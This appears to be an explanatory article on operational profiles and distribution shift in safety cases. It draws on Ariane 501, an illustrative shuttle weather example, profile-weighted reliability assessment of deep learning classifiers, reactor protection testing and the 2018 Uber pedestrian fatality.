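# Operational profiles and shift detection: arguing safety when a system meets conditions outside its record

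## Why a safety record holds only for the conditions behind it

Engineers who argue that a machine is safe enough to use often cite its record of flights, trips or test runs without a dangerous failure. This record usually goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The record is relevant to future safety only to the extent that future conditions resemble those in which it was collected. Engineers therefore describe the conditions of use in an operational profile, which lists the situations a system will meet and how often each will arise. They use shift detection to notice when conditions in service have come to differ from that profile.

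### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence started, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software that had worked on the previous launcher, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a launcher's attitude and movement and sends the data to the main computer. Ariane 5 carried nearly the same unit as Ariane 4. One software routine aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this extra running time so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

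The routine calculated a quantity related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, whose largest value is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. The quantity exceeded that limit, the conversion raised an error, and the unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The back-up unit ran the same software and had stopped less than a tenth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read a diagnostic bit pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection.

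The designers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that later overflowed, because they reasoned that physics limited the values or that the margin was large. This was true for Ariane 4, whose trajectory in the first 40 seconds kept the variable that later overflowed well below the limit. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

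The tests also left out the new flight path, although the supplier's environmental tests of the unit were more severe than Ariane 5 required. Simulations of the complete flight used software in place of the real unit, partly because the project regarded the unit as already qualified. Lions accepted the technical arguments for this substitution but still saw "a definite risk" in treating the unit as validated "by previous use on Ariane 4". When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, the failure recurred. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics among the corrective measures.

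Lions blamed the shutdown rule as well as the trajectory, since a processor that kept sending its best estimates might have saved the flight. But the overflow itself came from running old software in new conditions, and no number of Ariane 4 flights would have provided information about it.

### Demands, profiles and domains

A safety record is measured in demands. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a trip, a landing or a request to shut down a reactor. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails dangerously on one demand drawn at random from its conditions of use. Operational evidence is data from real or realistic operation, including the number of demands the system handled without failure.

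Software failures can be described with probabilities even though software gives the same response every time to the same input in the same state. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explain that the uncertainty arises because nobody knows exactly which inputs trigger a fault or which inputs will come next. They define the size of a fault as the probability that a randomly chosen demand triggers it, so the size depends on how the software is used. The Ariane fault had a size of practically zero on Ariane 4's trajectories and close to one on Ariane 5's.

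Even within one pattern of use, some faults cause failures far more often than others. Strigini and Littlewood cite a study by E. N. Adams of IBM software in which about 30% of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A system can build up a long record without failures while it contains faults like these, and a change of use can then make one of them cause failures much more often.

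The operational profile describes the pattern of use. Formally, it is a probability distribution over the demands a system will meet, so it covers both what can occur and how often. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, and it contains no frequencies. For example, an ODD could be "dry roads, rain or light snow, below 40 km/h". Turning it into a profile requires adding how many trips fall under each condition.

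Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that assessors of self-driving vehicles need to know how probable scenarios are within the operational design domain (ODD), as well as which ones are possible. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives the same streets in winter and summer. The car and the road network stay the same, but the proportions of rain, darkness and glare change. In the paper's illustrative figures, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The car can therefore have a different probability of failure in each season, even if the ODD is the same.

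For systems that learn from data, the distinction also applies to the training set. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for a validated ODD from which developers draw their data, and for an input distribution that reflects the intended operating environment. A data set can meet the first requirement but not the second if, for example, it includes every permitted kind of weather but has almost no examples of one of them.

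### The weighted sum

Zhao gives the link between profile and failure probability in its simplest form. Take every possible demand, write 1 beside it if the system would fail dangerously on it and 0 if it would not, multiply each entry by the probability of that demand, and add up the results. Nobody can list every demand of a real vehicle, so in practice engineers group demands into conditions. The sum then becomes

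P(failure) = Σ P(c) × q(c)

where c runs over the conditions, P(c) is the share of demands that fall under condition c, and q(c) is the failure probability per demand within that condition. The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every demand. The profile supplies P(c). The system's own behaviour determines q(c), given the mix of demands inside each condition.

The following example and its numbers are invented to illustrate how the formula works. An automated shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route in city A, and each trip counts as one demand. The operator then puts the same shuttle, with the same software, on a route in city B that differs from the first only in how often it rains and snows.

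| Weather | Failure probability per trip | Share of trips, city A | Contribution, city A | Share of trips, city B | Contribution, city B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 0.90 × 10⁻⁶ | 88% | 0.88 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain | 10⁻⁵ | 9.9% | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Snow | 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% | 20.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All trips | | 100% | 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 21.88 × 10⁻⁶ |

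In city A the illustrative shuttle fails dangerously with probability 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ per trip, or about once in 346,000 trips. In city B the probability is 2.19 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 46,000 trips. The shuttle is the same in both cities, but the risk per trip is about 7.6 times higher in city B, and nearly all of the increase comes from snow. An ODD that permits dry, rainy and snowy weather covers both cities and does not show this difference in risk.

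After enough trips in city A, the operator would know the figure of 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ very precisely, but it would still be wrong for city B. As Zhao notes, further observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not correct an unrepresentative profile.

The formula also shows when old evidence applies to a new environment. Strigini and Littlewood observe that assessors can calculate reliability there without new tests if they know that reliability within each mode of operation is unchanged and what fraction of time the system will spend in each mode. The table's last column is such a calculation. If the operator knows the three failure probabilities but not city B's weather, the overall failure probability can only be placed between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the values it averages. This thousandfold range is a fair measure of how much the claim depends on the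 profile.

The condition that reliability stays the same within each mode is hard to meet, because a broad category like "snow" covers many different demands. If snow in city B tends to fall at night, or lies deeper, the mix of demands has changed, and the illustrative 10⁻³ from city A may no longer apply even though the software responds to each scene as before. Using narrower categories reduces this problem but leaves less data for each one.

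The same weighting applies to measured scores. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A hypothetical user whose questions resemble the first set nine times in ten would get right answers about 87% of the time, compared with about 59% for a user with the opposite mix. Neither user could work out their figure from the model alone, without knowing their mix of questions.

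### Kinds of distribution shift

The difference between city A and city B is an example of distribution shift, which means that the data met in use has a different distribution from the data behind the evidence. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) sort these shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In their notation, x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is its correct label. The probability of meeting input x is p(x), and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct label given x.

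Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

Under label shift, p(y), the frequency of each label, changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for a given label, stays the same. For example, a detector of road users might move from a suburb with few cyclists to a city centre with many, where the cyclists look much the same. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with its extreme form, in which a class appears that was absent from the training data.

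Under concept shift, p(x) stays the same while p(y|x) changes, so the old answer to a familiar input is now wrong. Suppose a vehicle uses its speed and the view ahead to determine when to brake. Once its tyres are worn, it needs to brake earlier for the same speed and view.

A real change can involve more than one type of shift. Hodge and colleagues list a car built for American roads and imported to Britain as a source of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. That seems incomplete, because traffic in Britain keeps to the left, so there is also concept shift in the correct position on an otherwise identical stretch of road.

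The shuttle's move is simpler, because the example fixes everything except the weather. The distribution of its inputs is p(x) = Σ P(c) × p(x|c), where p(x|c) describes what the shuttle encounters in weather c. Between the two cities only the shares P(c) differ. Snow looks the same in both, the right way to drive in it is the same, and so is the shuttle's response. For the task of driving, this is covariate shift. (For a component whose only job is to name the weather, the same move would be label shift, since the labels themselves have become more or less common.)

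Ariane 5 also met a change in its inputs, but a more severe one. One in a thousand trips in City A's record was snowy, and with enough such trips an operator could estimate the failure probability in snow and give it a new weight. None of Ariane 4's flights had Ariane 5's horizontal velocity. Reweighting that record could not have revealed the fault, because the formula would have needed a q(c) that nobody had observed.

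Engineers can respond to a possible mismatch between record and use in four ways, alone or in combination. The shuttle's operator could improve the operational profile by studying city B's weather before opening the route. It could limit operation by keeping the shuttle in its depot when snow is forecast. It could use on-board and fleet-wide checks to detect unfamiliar scenes or a change in the weather over a season. It could also set procedures for what the shuttle and its staff do when a check raises an alarm.

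## How an operational profile is built

The shares in the shuttle's weather table were given, but in practice somebody has to choose the conditions and find out how often each one arises. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and two co-authors developed the operational profile for this purpose in a 1987 book on software reliability. In *The Operational Profile* (1996), Musa recalls that they wanted tests to be as realistic as possible and reliability figures to reflect that realism.

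### From customers to operations

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, builds the operational profile by first developing a sequence of coarser ones: customer, user, system-mode and functional. The table applies this sequence to the shuttle, using invented figures for a manufacturer that sells to several operators.

| Profile | What receives a share | Illustrative shares of all trips |
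| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Groups of buyers who will use the system in the same way | City operators 80%, airport operators 20% |
| User | Groups of people who use it in the same way | Passengers who need the ramp 8% (5% in cities, 20% at airports), others 92% |
| System-mode | Ways of running the system | Automatic driving 98%, remote guidance by staff 2% |
| Functional | Tasks as the requirements describe them | Automatic without ramp 90.16%, automatic with ramp 7.84%, guided without ramp 1.84%, guided with ramp 0.16% |
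| Operational | Tasks as the finished software performs them | As above, but automatic with ramp splits into raised platform 5.88% and low kerb 1.96% |

The 8% in the user row is a weighted sum, 80% × 5% + 20% × 20%. Engineers can write the functional profile before any software exists, because it depends only on the requirements. In the example, the requirements contain a single ramp task, but the programmers wrote separate routines for platforms and kerbs, so the operational profile needs a share for each routine.

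A tester with 10,000 test trips would give 196 of them to the low kerb and 9,016 to automatic trips without the ramp. Musa argues that with this allocation, the most-used operations will have received the most testing if the schedule cuts testing short. That makes sense for a commercial telephone product, but a safety case also needs directed tests of rare conditions, because this allocation gives them few trips.

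Operations can be specific. In slides on a call-forwarding service, Musa (1999) lists "process voice call" for a subscriber without a pager, where somebody answers, as one operation with a probability of 0.18. But Gittens, Lutfiyya and Bauer argue in *An extended operational profile model* that operations alone do not adequately represent use in most industrial applications. The shuttle example supports their argument, since the same driving operation is a thousand times more likely to fail in snow than on a dry road. In *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, Juhlin (1992) dealt with a related problem at AT&T, where customers varied too much for one test environment to represent them. He divided the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, which reduced the variety to a set of environments that a commercial test team could set up.

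### Choosing the demand

Musa's sequence assumes that the engineer already knows what to count. Strigini and Littlewood begin with how to choose this unit of demand. It should match the reliability requirement, and the outcome of one demand should not affect the chance of failure on the next. A shuttle trip meets the second condition fairly well, but a single camera frame does not, because the next frame shows almost the same scene and a system that misreads one will probably misread both. Strigini and Littlewood warn that the estimated failure probability will be too optimistic if the analyst treats test runs that fail together in this way as independent.

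Test cases are rarely perfectly independent. Telephone calls are a natural unit for testing an exchange, yet each call alters the exchange's records and may prompt further calls. Testers can still treat calls as independent if they have reason to think that the details of one hardly affect the next, for example if they inspect the design and find that the software overwrites the relevant data when a call ends. Strigini and Littlewood note that testers often make this assumption about the machine without noticing.

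The engineer then lists everything that can influence the outcome of a demand. Besides the explicit inputs, this may include their timing, the software's stored variables and the load on the computer. When successive inputs depend on one another, the test input has to be a trajectory, the full sequence of inputs from the start of the demand to its end. A shuttle's position, speed and camera view change together, so drawing each reading at random would mostly produce situations that cannot occur.

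The next step is to divide use into subprofiles, one for each mode of operation or environment of interest. The complete profile is the sum of these subprofiles, each weighted by its share of use, as with the shuttle's weather conditions. Whether to average over environments depends on the decision being made. A company that wants to predict its total losses from breakdowns can use an average profile, but a dangerous plant that needs its own licence also needs its own profile. If cities A and B run equal numbers of shuttle trips, their average failure probability on the illustrative figures is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, which is more than four times the value for city A and little more than half the value for city B.

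### Why separate distributions are not enough

Within each subprofile, the engineer has to specify the joint distribution of the inputs, which gives the probability of each combination of values. Strigini and Littlewood show why with the example of a program that reads descriptions of hospital patients. Suppose 45% of patients are male and 10% have surnames of more than four letters. A test generator can reasonably multiply the two and make 4.5% of its patients men with long surnames. But if 10% of patients are pregnant, the same multiplication makes 4.5% of them pregnant men. To prevent this, the engineer has to specify also that no men are pregnant, or that pregnant women make up 10% of all patients.

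This kind of error is easy to spot when a combination is absurd, but much harder when the profile only overstates or understates how often the combination occurs. In the ramp example, multiplying 2% by 8% assumed that passengers need the ramp as often on guided trips as on automatic ones. If staff usually take over because a parked van is blocking the ramp, the true share of guided ramp trips is higher than 0.16%, but the table would not show this.

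### Writing the probabilities down

Listing every possible input with its probability is hopeless for most programs. Strigini and Littlewood offer three alternatives, which engineers can combine:

- A mathematical function can describe a variable, such as a normal distribution for the weight of parts on an assembly line.
- A list can give the probability of each of a manageable number of subsets, as the shuttle's weather table does. It leaves open how likely the individual inputs within each subset are.
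- A process can generate inputs with roughly the right frequencies, even if nobody can write those frequencies down. Examples are a simulator of the environment and the replay of recorded operation.

The generating process preserves dependence between variables if it is realistic. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a simulator that runs slower than real time. Messages that would have arrived together in service reach the software one by one, so the software may never have to choose between them. Recordings contain real sequences, but they have their own errors and may be too few. A plant whose safety system has had to shut it down ten times can supply only ten realistic demands, far too few to support a strong claim about a replacement for that system.

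A test profile can differ from real use for three reasons. The engineer may have the wrong idea of what happens in service, the simplified description may distort what the engineer does know, or the generated tests may not match the description. To illustrate the third, Strigini and Littlewood imagine control software that behaves quite differently within a narrow range of temperatures that occurs 1% of the time. A small flaw in the random number generator could produce the wrong proportion of these temperatures, so they recommend specifying the 1% explicitly.

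Sampling error would remain even if the profile were perfectly accurate. In 1,000 trips drawn at random from city A's illustrative profile, the expected number of snowy trips is one, but there is a 37% chance of drawing none. Strigini and Littlewood's remedy is proportional stratified sampling, in which the tester fixes the number of cases from each subset in advance according to its share. The sample for city A would then match the profile, with exactly one snowy trip, though one trip is very little evidence about snow.

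Standard statistical tests can check whether the generated cases match the intended distribution, but as Strigini and Littlewood point out, they cannot show that the software will encounter that distribution in use.

### Images and sensor streams

If a program's only input is a temperature, its operational profile has to describe the distribution of one number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and nobody can write down their joint distribution. Labels such as "snow" or "pedestrian" divide images into manageable subsets, but a learned model's errors do not correspond neatly to those labels. The model may classify one image correctly and misclassify another that people cannot distinguish from it. Researchers call the misclassified image an adversarial example, whether or not an adversary made it.

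The data also tend to have the wrong proportions. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model performs well on every category. A balanced set might contain as many snowy scenes as dry ones. This helps the model learn about snow, but the average error rate on the set is a poor estimate of the error rate in a city where it snows on one trip in a thousand.

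The same group proposes a way to combine the profile with evidence about small changes to the input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, estimate the probability that a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, gets a random input from operation wrong. They use the weighted sum again, with tiny regions of the input space in place of weather conditions:

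1. Measure how close together two data points with different correct labels can lie. Divide the input space into cells smaller than this, so that each cell should have a single correct label.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell from the data. The method places a smooth bump of probability on every data point, adds the bumps together, and multiplies the height at the cell's centre by the cell's volume. This step does not need labels.
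3. Find the correct label for each cell. A cell with data takes the label of its points. An empty cell takes the label that the model itself predicts most often there. If a cell contains points with different labels, the method assumes that the model always fails in it.
4. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the model's answer differs from the label.
5. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability, and add up the results.

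Zhao and colleagues take their running example from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The model has to sort points on a square into two classes, as it might sort traffic lights into red and green. They divided the square into a grid of 250 by 250 cells, and based the cell size on the distance between the closest points with different labels. They added two synthetic data sets of the same type, one sparse and one dense, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

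| Data set | Error on test data | Average failure rate over cells | Failure rate weighted by profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, weighting by the operational profile raises the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also concentrated. On MNIST, the weighting reduces the rate by about two thirds.

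The gap between the first and last columns is harder to interpret. If the data are a random sample of operation, as the method assumes, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity as the method, yet on the sparse set it is almost ten times higher. Zhao and colleagues explain that models trained on such simple points are very robust to small changes. The treatment of empty cells probably also contributes. The method labels an empty cell by the model's own vote, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method counts every wrong answer as correct. The much smaller gap on the dense set fits this explanation.

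The upper confidence limits also need care. For the Siemens example, Zhao and colleagues give a limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives that number only if the column labelled "variance" actually contains standard deviations. If the entries are variances, the limit is about 0.88%. They report no limits for the image collections.

Images also raise a problem of scale, because the number of cells multiplies with each added dimension. With 250 divisions on each axis, two dimensions give 62,500 cells and eight give about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image into 8 or 16 numbers, then divided that smaller space into cells. They tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run would take about 43 hours on one machine.

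They suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of the profile, and then assigning the rest either a failure rate of 100% or the average rate of the tested cells. Assigning 100% is the cautious choice, but it adds one percentage point to the overall estimate, so the estimated failure rate can't fall below 1% however good the model is. Using the average removes that floor by assuming that rare inputs are no harder than common ones. That assumption would be badly wrong for the illustrative shuttle, whose snowy trips make up 0.1% of all trips in city A but a third of the risk.

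Zhao and colleagues list further assumptions that they consider hard to justify in practice, including that the estimates for different cells are independent of one another. Engineers can estimate the cells' probabilities from unlabelled records of earlier operation or from simulation, so the data set does not also have to serve as the profile. The method treats successive inputs as independent and produces a failure rate per image. To convert that into a rate per trip for a sensor stream, engineers also need a model of how errors on successive frames combine and whether they lead to danger.

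In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the method part of a larger argument that derives requirements for learned components from a safety target for the whole system. They apply it to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. They found only two earlier studies that explicitly used the operational profile to test learned models, although the practice was well established for conventional software.

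### Measuring whether a set of scenarios is representative

Developers of automated vehicles usually test with a scenario suite, a collection of described situations such as "urban road, night, rain, heavy traffic". Several groups have proposed ways to measure how far the proportions in the suite differ from those on the road. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reviews these measures. Hiller and colleagues, for instance, compare recorded driving with statistics from maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Most of these measures rely on the reference data being an accurate picture of real use, which is doubtful when such data are scarce.

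Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare the suite with an uncertain estimate instead. They start from an assumed profile, perhaps from experts or published statistics, and give it a weight equal to some number of imaginary observations. They then update it with real observations. Because the right weight is debatable, they calculate the result for a range of weights. Suppose the shuttle's operator starts from city A's 0.1% share of snow, gives it a weight of between 5 and 20 trips, and then sees 2 snowy trips among 100 in city B. The estimated share of snow lies between (20 × 0.001 + 2) / 120 = 1.7% and (5 × 0.001 + 2) / 105 = 1.9%. This interval covers only the doubt about the weight. It doesn't cover chance variation in which trips were sampled, although 100 trips could easily have included no snowy trips, or four.

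One of their two measures of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

D = ½ Σ |suite share − real share|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any group of conditions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, compares each with their average on a logarithmic scale.

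Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a worked example in which five two-way factors, such as clear or adverse weather, produce 32 categories, and a suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately over-represents difficult conditions. They report a total variation distance of between 0.0011 and 0.0045 and call the suite highly representative. That conclusion appears circular. The reported distances grow almost exactly in proportion to the weight of the assumed profile, as they would if the suite's own 1,600 counts had been used as the observations of real operation. The distance between the suite and the assumed profile is about 0.1 when calculated directly from the published probabilities and weightings. The example therefore shows how the calculation works but gives no evidence about a real suite. The researchers do list the dependence between suite and reference data as a problem for future work,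 along with correlated scenarios and tests on larger, more realistic data sets.

Two profiles can also be a small distance apart but differ greatly in risk, because the formula weights every condition equally. The distance between the illustrative profiles of cities A and B is only ½ × (2% + 0.1% + 1.9%), or 0.02, but the extra snow within that 0.02 is enough to account for nearly all of the shuttle's higher risk in city B.

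## Why the profile must include rare but expected conditions

An operational profile can give nearly every condition its correct share and still miss much of the risk if the system often fails in the few conditions the profile omits. Many of these conditions are rare but expected, which means that engineers can name them before the system enters service and that they will occur sooner or later, even though they seldom or never appear in the existing data. For the shuttle in city A, examples include snow, a fallen tree, a failed traffic light and low sun on a wet road.

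Nobody can name every condition in advance. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw. Many data sets for training object detectors do not contain them, so a detector would generally classify a scooter and its rider as a pedestrian. ISO 21448, an international standard on road vehicle hazards that arise without a fault in the usual sense, distinguishes known from unknown scenarios. Abrecht and colleagues explain that it requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles in service for new risks.

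Engineers can give a named condition a share in the profile, test the system in it and estimate how likely the system is to fail there. For unforeseen conditions, they can only estimate what share of operation such conditions might make up, and prepare the system to respond when one occurs. Whether a condition is foreseen depends on how hard people have looked for it. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was new, but the project partners could have worked it out in advance from the planned trajectory.

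### What happens when snow is missing

In city A, snow falls on 0.1% of the illustrative shuttle's trips but accounts for 35% of its risk. If the operator's profile omitted snow, the dry and rainy trips would give a failure probability of 1.89 × 10⁻⁶ per trip instead of 2.89 × 10⁻⁶. An operator might tolerate that error. In city B, the same omission would give 1.92 × 10⁻⁶, but the true figure is more than eleven times higher.

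A short record may not reveal the omission. Even if trips are independent, 1,000 trips in city A have a 37% chance of including no snow, and the operator would need about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of at least one with snow.

Snowy trips come in clusters, which makes a gap in the record even more likely. Suppose the shuttle makes 50 trips a day and snow, when it comes, lasts all day. Snow on 0.1% of trips then means snow on one day in 1,000. A record of 1,000 trips covers only 20 days, and the chance that none of them is snowy is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one snowy day, the shuttle would have to run for about 3,000 days, which is more than eight years. These figures also assume that each day's weather is independent of the next, whereas a 20-day trial in July would contain no snow.

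The operator also learns less from trips in snow because they come in clusters. Fifty trips on one snowy day share the same snow depth, temperature and road conditions, so they are much weaker evidence about snow in general than 50 trips on 50 snowy days.

### Systems that act only in rare events

For some safety systems, every demand is rare. A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they cross set limits. Years of normal operation show how often it shuts the reactor down needlessly, but may include no occasion when it had to act. Even ten necessary shutdowns, all successful, would rule out only failure probabilities above about 26% per demand, at 95% confidence.

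Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, therefore took their test profile from accidents. They tested a digital system that controls and protects an experimental water loop in the Advanced Test Reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. The reactor had a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and how likely each is. They sampled accident sequences from this model, simulated how pressure, temperature and flow in the loop would change during each one, and fed the resulting signals to the real system to see whether it ordered a shutdown.

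None of the 10,000 such tests revealed a defect in the system's logic. One apparent failure did not recur, and Chu and colleagues attributed it to the test equipment. Some shutdown signals came slightly early or late, probably because of inaccuracy in the modules that convert analogue signals.

If a system passes all 10,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, but this figure is an average over the mix of accidents in the tests. Chu and colleagues note that a loss of coolant and a broken steam generator tube would send a protection system different patterns of signals and exercise different parts of its logic, so the failure probability may differ between them. If one kind of accident supplied 1% of the tests, those 100 successes would show, with the same confidence, only that the failure probability for that accident is below about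 3%, and an accident missing from the risk assessment would not have been tested.

Duplicate equipment does not necessarily protect against rare conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that certain events or plant conditions can trigger the same hidden design defect in every redundant part of a safety system. All the parts are exposed to the rare condition together, as both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units were.

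### Pedestrians outside crosswalks

A system's design can omit an everyday condition. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The vehicle was on its second loop of an established test route. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path.

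An earlier report from the investigation found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object (Streetsblog SF, 2019), and with each change it failed to predict where she was going.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors. It also found that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" from the system's limitations, including its inability to handle a person crossing midblock.

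People cross roads outside crosswalks in every city, so this condition counts as "anticipated". The omission could also have carried over into testing, because a functional profile comes from the requirements. If the design made no provision for these pedestrians, a tester might have left them out of the profile too. The system could then have passed every test, run in the profile's proportions, without encountering one of them.

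### The long tail in driving perception

Road traffic includes many conditions that are each rare but together too common to ignore, which researchers call the long tail of the distribution. Abrecht and colleagues give two reasons why learned perception models handle these conditions poorly. Some kinds of object appear so rarely in a data set that the model may never learn to recognise them as well as common ones. The usual training method also gives each example equal weight, so errors on rare objects barely affect the quantity that training minimises. Safety engineers, by contrast, typically measure risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent mild one.

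Test scores have the same weakness. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, describe an image model evaluated on a data set in which few images contain people. Its errors on those images hardly affect the overall score, and a model with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses within the remaining 1%. They argue that estimating error rates against a reference distribution discourages developers from looking for such cases. They recommend that developers design tests for corner cases and rank them by how severe a failure would be.

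Their criticism applies to a single average score, but a profile with separate conditions largely avoids it. The weighted sum shows what snow contributes, and it can include severity as a third factor:

expected harm = Σ P(c) × q(c) × s(c)

where s(c) is the average harm from a dangerous failure in condition c. If the illustrative shuttle's failures in snow did three times as much harm as its other failures, snow's share of expected harm in city A would be 61%. Corner-case tests without frequencies can show that a weakness exists, but not whether it accounts for most of the risk or almost none.

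### Where the list comes from

A system's own record is a poor source of rare conditions, so engineers turn to hazard analysis and near-miss reports. In a hazard analysis, they identify the ways a system could cause harm and what would have to happen first. A reactor's risk assessment, for example, lists accident sequences with their estimated frequencies. Near-miss reports add conditions in which a vehicle or its driver almost failed, and there are many more near misses than crashes.

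Public statistics can show how often conditions occur, as well as which conditions to expect. City A's weather service may have decades of data on snow, even if the shuttle has run for only one summer. Strigini and Littlewood note that engineers can take the distribution of wind speeds at a given altitude from general meteorological knowledge, without studying the system the wind will affect. Traffic counts and crash databases provide similar information for roads, though people walking at night on a particular street may not appear in either.

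Experts fill some of the remaining gaps. Strigini and Littlewood expect useful judgements from engineers who know a physical plant well. They are more doubtful about forecasts of how people will use a new system, since people often use new functions in ways nobody foresaw. Adding a function can also change how often people use the old ones. For example, if the shuttle's operator added late-night trips, a larger share of passengers might cross the road in the dark to reach a stop.

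Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant property of the open road. But the list of conditions does not have to be complete, because a condition cannot add more to the failure probability than its own share of demands. Suppose the shuttle's operator aims for 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per trip. The operator can leave out conditions that together arise on one trip in ten million, because they can add at most 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the target, even if the shuttle fails every time. A fallen tree that blocks the route on one trip in 10,000 has to stay on the list, because it alone could cause dangerous failures at ten times the target rate.

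Another objection is that the frequencies of rare conditions are often guesses, but the operator can calculate how much a guess affects the result. If experts place snow in city A anywhere between 0.05% and 0.5% of trips, the illustrative failure probability lies between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per trip. Omitting snow from the profile amounts to guessing a frequency of zero, which gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, below that range. A limit on how much more frequent any condition could become would also limit how much the overall failure probability could grow.

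The objection is stronger when the target failure rate is very low. Strigini and Littlewood warn that small errors in a profile, which hardly affect a claimed failure rate of 10⁻³, could seriously undermine a claim of 10⁻⁶. They know of no definitive way to measure how accurate a test profile is. They advise engineers to keep collecting data in service and compare it with the test profile, since even an informal comparison would reveal gross differences.

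### Testing snow without waiting for it

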